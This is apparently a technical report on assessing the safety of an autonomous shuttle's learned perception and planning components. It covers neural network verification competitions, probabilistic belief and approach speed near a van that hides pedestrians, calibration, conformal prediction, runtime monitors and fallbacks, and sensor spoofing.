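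Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values).

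Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that these could not rule out faulty advice somewhere in the networks' continuous range of inputs. Their tool, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a given property. It allows a neuron's value to be temporarily wrong while it adjusts the others, and splits on a neuron only after repeated attempts to correct it. This avoids most splits. Although each network had 300 neurons, the deepest chain of splits for each property averaged between 21 and 69.

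They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Held for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 8 |
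| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 3 |
| Six rules for particular regions, each for one network | 6 | Held for 4, violated by 1, no answer for 1 | 100 |

The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Checking one of the six regional rules on a single network took 50 hours. That rule requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

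The 35 violations were acceptable behaviour that the property was too strict to allow. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the other aircraft is far away. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

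### What the tools can do now

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports how seven tools performed on 25 sets of problems. The organisers limited the total time for each set to six hours. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The hardware differed from that used in 2017, but the fall from days to hours is still a large improvement.

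The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. Its results on some of the sets were:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers for medical and chatbot safety | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| Image classifiers, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 87.5% |
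| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 64.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 62.5% |

"Solved" includes finding a counterexample, so these percentages do not show how often the networks behaved correctly. They also understate what the tools can do with ordinary images, because the image problems exclude cases that a basic method could already prove.

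The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The vision transformers are tiny, but their internal calculations are harder to bound than those of the larger image classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change.

A high score can also come from a very small input set. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a classifier for indoor robots gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the permitted movements were, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than the shuttle's camera moves whenever a wheel hits a bump.

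The problems closest to pedestrian detection use a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels. A tool has to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object after any small change to the pixels. The winning tool solved 85% of these problems. Even a complete set of proofs would cover only small changes to the chosen images, and would not show that the detector finds a child in a dark coat who appears in none of them.

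### Following a network through a control loop

Reachability analysis extends a proof from one decision to many. For example, in a cruise-control problem from Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, a car is following another at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind, when the car in front slows down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every tenth of a second.

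The tool first bounds the accelerations that the network could command from any possible starting state. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state that the two cars could be in a tenth of a second later. The tool repeats this from the new set, covering five seconds in 50 rounds. The required gap is ten metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that the gap never falls below this, and each took between about 0.1 and 3 seconds.

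A verification tool cannot describe the reachable states exactly, so in each round it encloses them in a slightly larger shape, and the excess carries over into the next round. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's calculated set grew out of control. The problem was still unsolved a year later.

Frequent decisions make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a moving cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA was the only tool to prove that this controller works, and it did so only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original size.

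Splitting the starting set helps but takes more computing time. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes to prove that a small drone reaches and holds its target height. CORA described sets differently and took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the same property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

The tools completely settled 10 of the competition's 12 sets of problems, all except the docking problem and the full version of the pole problem. These results include a disproof, in which three tools showed that an aeroplane controller breaks its requirements. None of the controllers had more than 1,000 neurons.

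Developers can make a controller easier to verify by training it on whole sets of nearby states. For a robot steering round an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the usual way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on such sets.

A proof that a system is safe for five seconds does not cover what happens after that. An invariant like Rueß and Burton's has no time limit, because it shows that the vehicle never leaves the safe set. Kaulen and colleagues include 12 problems of this kind, for simple systems described by two to six numbers. The winning tool solved all of them, but half of its answers were counterexamples rather than proofs.

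### Putting a camera in the proof

The controllers in the loop competition receive quantities such as position and speed directly. To prove properties of a controller that uses a camera, a tool would also need a formula that turns the vehicle's position into an image, and nobody has one for a real street.

A set of problems in VNN-COMP avoids this difficulty for a taxiing aircraft by replacing the camera with a generative network. This network produces an artificial image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Each image goes straight into the network that steers the aircraft. Together, the two networks form one larger network with only four inputs, few enough for a tool to analyse.

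The property is that the steering command stays within a margin of a simple linear formula in each small region. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other. The proofs concern single steering commands, so they do not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. An analyst could make a reachability analysis easier by using the linear formulas in place of the network.

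These proofs cover only the images that the generative network can produce. They do not cover a wet taxiway or a dirty lens if the network has never produced images with those conditions, and two numbers cannot represent everything that might change outside the aircraft.

In a related set of problems, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second estimates the distance from the image. Of 21 checks on whether the two distances agree, 12 ended in counterexamples. Only an error by the second network would matter on a road, but a counterexample alone does not show whether that network misestimated the distance or the first placed the vehicle incorrectly.

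### What a proof leaves open

Proving a property may not establish that a network is safe. All 42 networks tested met the requirement never to report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on, but a network that advised turning towards the intruder would also have met it. Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

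Even a property of the whole loop can be a poor test of safety. In one of the ARCH-COMP problems, an aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. At the end of that time, they are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so they could break the rule without a near-collision, or obey it and still be too close when they meet.

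The inputs covered by a proof may not include every situation the system meets. Engineers can prove that a decision network brakes for every pedestrian whose reported distance and speed lie within certain ranges. The proof does not cover a pedestrian outside those ranges. It also does not cover one whom the detector has missed or a van has hidden, because the network's input is the belief state, which does not include her.

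In a proof about a control loop, the model of everything outside the network also matters. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists several ways in which a real system can differ from its model, including noisy sensors, imprecise actuators, uncertain physical parameters and unpredictable execution times. Two ARCH-COMP results show how much such differences can matter:

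- When the descending aircraft starts at 22.5 feet per second, the tools prove the height rule if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration that the advice permits. If the pilot picks the worst one, they find a violation.
- Three tools proved that a pendulum controller works when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which modelled the same controller as updating continuously, found a violation.

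Verification tools usually assume exact arithmetic or round numbers themselves, while the deployed network runs on hardware with its own rounding. Katz and colleagues added checks to Reluplex to limit rounding errors but acknowledged that these did not guarantee correct results. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On the classifiers with 100 categories, the tool NNV declared 190 of the 200 properties proved. The organisers penalised none of these answers under the strict rule but counted 19 as wrong with the tolerance.

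The tools also contain bugs. The competition organisers included 50 problems, each designed with a hidden counterexample. One tool wrongly declared 12 of these safe, and another 18. An assessor should therefore ask for results from a second tool that works differently, or for a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

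### What proofs add to testing

Researchers who build these tools accept most of these limits, but they reply that a proof rules out a whole class of failures, including those that tests would almost never encounter. If a fault affects one in a million of the shuttle's demands, a test of 29,956 demands has about a 97% chance of missing it. A proof that covers the relevant inputs cannot miss it, provided the tool is correct.

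This advantage is modest for the shuttle, because a fault that affects one demand in a million uses only a hundredth of the permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴. It matters much more in aviation, where testing cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets.

The stronger reason to want proofs for the shuttle is that they do not depend on the operational profile. A proved rule holds for every input in its set, however often each one occurs, and even if somebody deliberately looks for the worst one.

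The shuttle's planner is the obvious place to start because it receives only a few numbers about each tracked pedestrian and uses rules written by people. Engineers could probably prove that it always yields when the tracker reports someone stepping out within a stated range. They could attempt the same proof for a small learned planner, and could build the proved rule into a filter that checks decisions during operation. The proof would rule out one cause of missed yields and help justify the assessor's prior belief about the planner. It would not cover the detector's misses or the pedestrian behind the van, so the assessor would still have to measure how often the whole shuttle fails to yield.

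## Assessing decisions made with missing, wrong or forged information

Engineers may be able to prove that the shuttle's planner yields to every pedestrian the tracker reports. The planner will still make bad decisions if the report is incomplete or wrong, which can happen at the crossing in four ways:

- The van blocks the view, so the sensors receive nothing from a pedestrian behind it.
- The pedestrian is in view, but noise, rain or an ordinary detector error corrupts the report.
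- The scene is unlike the training data, perhaps because she is wearing a carnival costume, and nobody knows how the detector will respond.
- Someone deliberately falsifies the information.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Taking more pictures can average out noise, but it does not show what is behind a van. Pinto separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in what is observed, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Thermal noise in a sensor is aleatoric, and engineers can measure its statistics. Uncertainty about how the detector will respond to the costume is epistemic, and they could reduce it by testing the detector on the costume. Measured statistics are little help against a forger, who can change tactics in response.

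### Belief as a probability

The hazard analysis compared reality with a belief that was either "present" or "absent". To choose sensibly under uncertainty, the shuttle needs a probability. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models an agent that has to act without seeing the full state of the world. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) uses one to advise drivers whether to stop, yield or go. For the shuttle, a POMDP would have these parts:

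- states *s*, which include the shuttle's position and speed and whether a pedestrian is about to cross;
- actions *a*, such as driving on, slowing down or stopping;
- a transition model *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- observations *o*, such as "the detector reports nobody";
- an observation model *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*), the probability of each observation in the new state;
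- a cost for each action in each state;
- an initial belief.

The belief *b*(*s*) is the probability of each state, given every action and observation so far. After a new action and observation, the shuttle updates it:

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*), summed over all states *s*.

The sum predicts where things will be after the action. The observation model then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The shuttle chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the present and later steps.

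Suppose the shuttle has a clear view. The detector reports nobody on 5% of occasions when a pedestrian is about to cross, and on 99% of occasions when nobody is. Since 1% of approaches require yielding, the initial probability of a pedestrian is 0.01. After one report of an empty crossing, it is

0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0005.

Now suppose the van hides the whole area from which she would step out. The detector then reports nobody 99% of the time whether she is there or not:

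0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.01.

The report has changed nothing. An assessor should check that the shuttle's observation model accounts for blocked lines of sight, because software that used the clear-view figures here would underestimate the danger by a factor of 20.

Repeated observations can cause a similar mistake. In the clear view, a second empty report would lower the probability to about 0.00003 if the detector's misses were independent. Misses in consecutive frames usually aren't independent, so software that assumes they are could wrongly calculate within a fraction of a second that the crossing is almost certainly empty.

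Solving a POMDP exactly is generally intractable, so planners use approximations. Cameras make this harder because the number of possible images is enormous. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) notes that belief-based planners cannot yet handle so many observations, and connects the planners to image classifiers. The planner's belief then depends on how well engineers know the classifier's error rates.

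### How fast to approach the van

Suppose a missed yield costs 1,000 times as much as an unnecessary stop. If *p* is the probability that a pedestrian is about to cross, driving on has an expected cost of 1,000*p*, and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Stopping is better when

1,000*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001.

With a clear view, one empty report lowers the probability to 0.0005, and the shuttle can drive on. When the van blocks the view, the probability stays at 0.01, ten times the threshold. A shuttle that could only stop or drive on would therefore stop whenever a van was parked there, and 99 of every 100 stops would be unnecessary.

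Slowing down is a better option because the shuttle can still stop if someone appears. Suppose a pedestrian becomes visible with 8 metres left, the shuttle takes 0.5 seconds to react, and it brakes at 4 m/s². The highest safe speed *v* satisfies

0.5*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) = 8,

which gives about 6.2 m/s (22 km/h). At 8 m/s (29 km/h), the shuttle would hit her at about 5.7 m/s (20 km/h). If a wet road halved the braking, the safe speed would fall to 4.7 m/s, and if she stepped out only 5 metres ahead on a dry road, it would be 4.6 m/s.

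A collision in Santa Monica shows why approach speed needs to be assessed separately from detection. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation. According to a company statement quoted by Education Week (2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. If so, a better detector would have made little difference, and an assessor would instead ask whether 17 mph was a suitable speed beside double-parked cars at school drop-off time.

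Some planners deal with hidden areas without estimating how likely it is that someone is there. The method in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) calculates everywhere a hidden road user could reach, and keeps emergency braking available as a fallback. In one scenario, a stationary vehicle was hidden just beyond the field of view. A version of the planner that considered only visible obstacles could not stop in time, while the full version slowed down beforehand. Engineers still have to decide how fast a hidden person might move, and a shuttle that assumed someone could sprint out from behind every van would hardly make any progress.

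### Testing for anticipation

Ordinary driving records contain few suitable encounters. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, replayed 33,648 recorded traffic scenes and found only three qualifying conflicts. They therefore inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into the recordings, controlling when each hazard became visible and when it would reach the car.

For each encounter, a program searched up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres. It labelled the encounter "reactive" if one of them could prevent a collision after the hazard appeared, and "anticipatory" if the car could avoid a collision only by acting earlier. The labels show whether a planner that crashed had missed an available safe response or had needed to act before the hazard appeared, which a collision count does not show. They depend on the manoeuvres searched and on a standard approach speed, so an assessor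 would have to recalculate them for the shuttle.

As the time between a cyclist's appearance and the potential collision increased, one planner's collision rate fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, but a learned planner's rose. Training the learned planner on safe manoeuvres cut its collision rate by 54.8 percentage points in reactive tests. It also made the planner more hesitant, so that it covered 12.7 metres less in eight seconds when there was no hazard.

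Hesitation can make a planner look safer than it is, so testers should pair each hidden-pedestrian scenario with an identical one without the pedestrian. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 such pairs. Extra training raised the share of scenarios without a predicted collision from 26% to 58% for one driving model and from 39% to 77% for another, while unnecessary braking in the pedestrian-free scenes never exceeded 1.3%. When the training left out pedestrian-free scenes, the collision-free rate reached 94%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately.

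Both models had learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle but still braked only weakly after the pedestrian appeared. On a full-sized car, safe passages rose from one in five runs to four in five. This is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to estimate a failure rate.

### Checking very small probabilities

The stopping threshold of 0.001 works only if the shuttle's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that pedestrians are present on a fraction *p* of the approaches to which the shuttle assigns probability *p*. To test this, the assessor groups approaches by assigned probability and compares that probability with the fraction of approaches in each group on which a fixed camera recorded a pedestrian on the far side of the van.

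Checking whether assigned probabilities are correct takes a lot of data when they are small. If the system assigns a probability of 0.001 to a pedestrian being present on each of 1,000 approaches, and that probability is correct, the assessor expects to see one pedestrian but has a 37% chance of seeing none. Estimating the true frequency to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96,000 approaches with that assigned probability.

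Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, can hide serious mistakes because it averages the differences between assigned probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the shuttle assigned a probability of 0.0001 at every parked van when the true frequency was 0.01. The calibration error would be 0.0099, but the shuttle's estimate would be too low by a factor of 100, and it would drive on when it should stop. The assessor should therefore check ratios as well as differences, particularly near the threshold.

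Good calibration is not enough. If the shuttle assigned a probability of 0.01 to every approach, it would be perfectly calibrated on average but would stop every time.

The cost ratio does not guarantee that the shuttle will meet its reliability target either. If the shuttle drove on when the probability of a pedestrian was just below 0.001 on each of its 1,000,000 approaches a year, with no later chance to stop, it would fail to yield as many as 1,000 times, and the target allows one failure. The average probability on the approaches where it drives on must therefore be about one in a million. At that level, a year of fleet data would contain only about one pedestrian to check the probability against.

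### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to obtain an error guarantee without trusting the model's probabilities. It produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, give the guarantee as

*P*(*y*ₙ₊₁ ∈ *C*(*x*ₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where *x*ₙ₊₁ is a new input, *y*ₙ₊₁ is its true answer, *C* is the set of answers and δ is the permitted error rate. The procedure has four steps:

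1. Collect *n* calibration cases with known answers that the developers did not use for training.
2. Score how badly the model's output fits each true answer, for example as one minus the probability it gave that answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For each new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

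With 99 cases and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. Suppose this is 0.8. If the model assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 0.3, its score is 0.7, so "pedestrian" stays in the set and the shuttle cannot treat the crossing as empty. If the probability is 0.05, the score is 0.95 and the method excludes "pedestrian" from the set.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the scores, so it rarely exceeds a high threshold.

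The position in step 3 cannot be greater than *n*, so *n* must be at least 1/δ − 1. For an error rate of 10⁻⁴, that is 9,999 cases. With fewer cases, the set always includes both answers, so the method can never rule out a pedestrian. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the worst score in the collection, so one mislabelled picture could determine it.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration collections the assessor might have drawn. With 9,999 independent cases, there is up to a 37% chance that the collection actually drawn gives an error rate above 10⁻⁴. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 29,956 cases, the same number as the failure-free test requires.

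The guarantee averages over situations as well. As with the reliability target, the assessor should count only demands, the approaches that require yielding, because the error rate could be 10⁻⁴ over all approaches but 1% on demands. The fleet takes a year to collect 9,999 demands, and even then the guarantee would not apply separately to children or to foggy evenings.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) starts from the premise that conformal safety guarantees for planning no longer hold if the vehicle meets an environment unlike the one used for calibration. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that changing the vehicle's own behaviour can have the same effect. For instance, if the operator slows the shuttle down, pedestrians may start to cross in front of it more often.

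Lin and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the working error rate δₜ after each observed outcome:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − *e*ₜ),

where *e*ₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. An error makes the next sets larger. Over a long enough period, the average error rate approaches δ however the data change. In tests that predicted the collisions of model and simulated race cars, this version achieved its guarantee where other methods failed.

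It would not suit the shuttle. With δ = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.01, the long-run guarantee becomes as precise as the target only after about a million outcomes, and a single error would stop the shuttle from ruling out a pedestrian for roughly the next 9,900 approaches. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has the exact position of every obstacle, which would not hold for the pedestrian behind the van.

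### Estimating performance by situation

Since an average can hide a dangerous situation, the assessor may want a separate estimate for each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for this. They divide the operating domain into combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, and count a component's successes *r* and failures *f* in each. From these they calculate

belief = *r*/(*r* + *f* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *f* + 2), expected success rate = belief + *a* × uncertainty,

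where *a* is the success rate assumed before any evidence, normally 0.5. With little evidence the estimate stays close to *a*, and the uncertainty is high. If the system is unsure of the conditions, it divides the result between them. For example, if it is 80% sure that it is foggy, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in clear weather.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then tested a pedestrian detector on a public set of 10,000 road images:

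| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detector did poorly in fog, which the overall figure does not show. Changing the assumed rate *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the fog estimate only from 22% to 28%, so the starting assumption does not explain the poor result. If the 22 outcomes were independent, a detector with a true success rate of 65% would do this badly less than once in 10,000 such tests. However, several of the people may appear in the same picture, in which case the outcomes are not independent and the evidence is weaker.

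When Herd and colleagues mislabelled some clear-weather results as fog, the fog estimate improved noticeably. An assessor therefore has to check the weather labels too, particularly for rare conditions, where a few wrong labels can hide a weakness.

The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have almost no data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as a nearby one, assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, and does not cover undefined conditions. The shuttle's assessor could use it to decide where to test next, but the results are based on counts of people in images, not of times the shuttle failed to yield.

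### Inputs unlike the training data

A scene can be within the operating domain but still unfamiliar to a model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) attributes such gaps to missing or faulty training data and to faulty learning. For example, the shuttle's domain might include snow even though its training pictures contained none.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare each new input with the training data. They are only indirectly useful for safety, because a model may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail on a familiar one. Lin and colleagues showed the first case with a controller that balances a pole on a cart. When they changed the pole's mass, the controller generally kept working, even though the motion was very different from that in training.

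Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. A domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. An unfamiliar-input monitor checked simple image properties such as brightness. A model-failure monitor compared the network's internal values with those it had produced during correct detections. The first three columns of results are shares of all 2,212 test images, and the last follows from them:

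| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model failure | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. The error rate among the accepted images was only slightly below the 20.2% that rejecting images at random would have left. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many images for safety-critical use.

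The unfamiliar-input monitor did better on artificially damaged images and rejected every strongly blurred one. However, it largely missed a moderate frosted-glass effect, presumably because the damage barely changed the properties it measured. This effect raised the network's error rate to 38.6%, but the monitor caught errors on only 6% of all images with this effect.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared monitors for a pedestrian detector by the percentage of people the detector found in the images each monitor accepted. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3%. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs raised this only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor, trained on examples of the detector's failures, raised it to 84.5% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

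This suggests that a monitor should learn to predict the detector's mistakes rather than look for novelty. But the advantage shrank in unfamiliar visual styles, such as sketches and cartoons, where the detector found 34.2% of people on average with the trained monitor and 29.1% without one. Zimmermann and colleagues report about 85% for these styles too in their conclusion, which contradicts their results. In rain, snow and fog, which are more relevant to a shuttle, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4% with the trained monitor.

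None of these methods would help with the parked van. A picture of a van beside an empty crossing is ordinary, and the detector correctly finds nobody visible in it.

### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

The shuttle also has to recognise when it is leaving its operating domain, for example because fog has become too thick. Hawkins and colleagues note that it may have no sensor for the condition that defines the boundary and may need a substitute. In their example, a car detects heavy rain from the rapid setting of its automatic windscreen wipers. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the permitted limit.

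Engineers should leave a margin when setting operating limits, because sensors are noisy, slow and subject to drift. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a drone allowed to fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, could use a simpler limit of 12 km/h. The operating range can also have gaps. A system for finding tumours in medical images might be valid only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, if those are the ages in its training data.

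Near the boundary, a system may switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". Engineers can prevent this by making it harder to re-enter the domain than to leave it. For instance, the shuttle could treat visibility below 60 metres as outside its domain and return to normal operation only after visibility had stayed above 80 metres for several minutes.

Hawkins and colleagues require evidence for four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering the domain. For each, the assessor asks what would happen if the system recognised the boundary too early, too late, wrongly or not at all, or kept its previous answer too long. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so the assessor may also need simulation and analysis. The design of the shuttle's fallback covers what the shuttle should do once it recognises the boundary.

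### When someone falsifies the information

The reliability estimates described so far assume that demands arise by chance, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose a rare pattern of light makes the shuttle miss a pedestrian on one demand in 100,000. By chance, that failure would happen about once in ten years, which is well within the target. But if an attacker could reproduce the pattern, the shuttle would fail almost every time they did. The figure of one in 100,000 depends on how often the pattern occurs naturally, so it doesn't apply to an attack.

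A record of 29,956 demands without a failure supports an upper limit on how often failures occur under the operational profile, but neither that record nor more random testing can show that there is no failure for an attacker to find. Failures may also no longer be isolated, because an attack that works on one shuttle will probably work on every other shuttle with the same software.

Forged data can also undermine the safeguards described above. The belief update treats a false report of an empty crossing the same as a true one. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee because an input chosen to cause an error is not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Dario and colleagues point out that a maliciously altered image can look ordinary to a person and can resemble the training data, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs may accept it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker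 might deceive both the detector and the monitor.

According to Pinto, security engineers assess an attack by how hard it would be to carry out, how severe its consequences would be and how much it would cost to prevent. An attack tree helps by breaking an attack into the steps it requires. Possible defences include encrypting and authenticating messages, controlling the supply of components and comparing readings from independent sensors. A second sensor helps most if it works on a different physical principle, since two identical cameras may share a weakness.

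The assessor should state that the shuttle's limit of 10⁻⁴ assumes genuine sensor data, and should assess security separately. A judgement that an attack would be "difficult" cannot be added to a failure probability, and it can become outdated as soon as someone publishes an easier method.

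## Monitoring decisions and falling back safely

Even after testing and analysis, the shuttle's main channel (its detector and planner) may fail more often than the target allows. Engineers can then add a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks decisions during operation and can block or replace them. They also need a fallback, an action that puts the shuttle in the lowest-risk state available when the main channel's decision looks unsafe.

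### From Simplex to doer, checker and fallback

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers run new control software on a machine without relying on that software for safety. A sophisticated controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, thoroughly verified controller as a backup. A decision module tracks the machine's physical state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller cannot recover. If the machine is balancing a pole, for example, the module must switch while the pole is still nearly upright.

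Schorn (2021) lists Simplex alongside older forms of redundancy, such as triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a component vote on the output. Voting protects against a fault in one copy, but three copies of the same network would all make the same mistake, such as failing to detect a child. Simplex avoids this weakness by using a backup with a different design.

In the three-channel doer/checker/fallback pattern, the doer proposes an action, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the fallback takes over after a rejection. In the car that Salako and Muhammad describe, the checker examines the doer's intermediate results, such as its list of detected objects, as well as its final command. A fault-tolerant selector then passes on the command or switches to the fallback. This kind of fallback usually abandons the original task, for instance by pulling over, whereas a Simplex backup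 can often continue it.

Fourastier and colleagues propose a trustworthiness module with a similar purpose. They discuss it alongside ways to limit safety violations by the cognitive functions, and they expect safety and security mechanisms to become tightly intertwined. That seems right for any checker, because an attacker who could disable it would remove the protection, and one who could trigger it at will could stop the whole fleet.

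### One control cycle

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, give 50 to 100 milliseconds as the control cycle of a self-driving car. With a cycle of 100 milliseconds, the shuttle would go through these steps ten times a second:

1. The main channel proposes a command, such as "continue at 6 m/s".
2. The checker predicts where the shuttle and the people around it could be over the next few seconds if the shuttle obeyed.
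3. The fallback channel prepares a braking manoeuvre that starts from where the shuttle will be at the end of the cycle.
4. If the predicted states are safe and the braking manoeuvre would still work, the selector passes on the command. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.
5. The shuttle logs the proposal, the verdict and the sensor data, so that analysts can later judge whether the checker was right.

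*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a similar sequence. Its monitor rejects a command if any predicted state is unsafe or would make the journey impossible to complete, and its fallback keeps to the lane and slows down. To be safe, a selector should also treat a command as having failed the check if either the main channel or the checker misses its deadline.

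Even a small delay in braking can cause a collision. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 6 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 7.5 metres to stop, which leaves half a metre to spare. The shuttle travels 0.6 metres per cycle. If engineers required three consecutive alarms before braking, to filter out false ones, the two extra cycles would add 1.2 metres and the shuttle would hit her at about 2.4 m/s. To keep the three-alarm rule, they would have to lower the approach speed to about 5.7 m/s.

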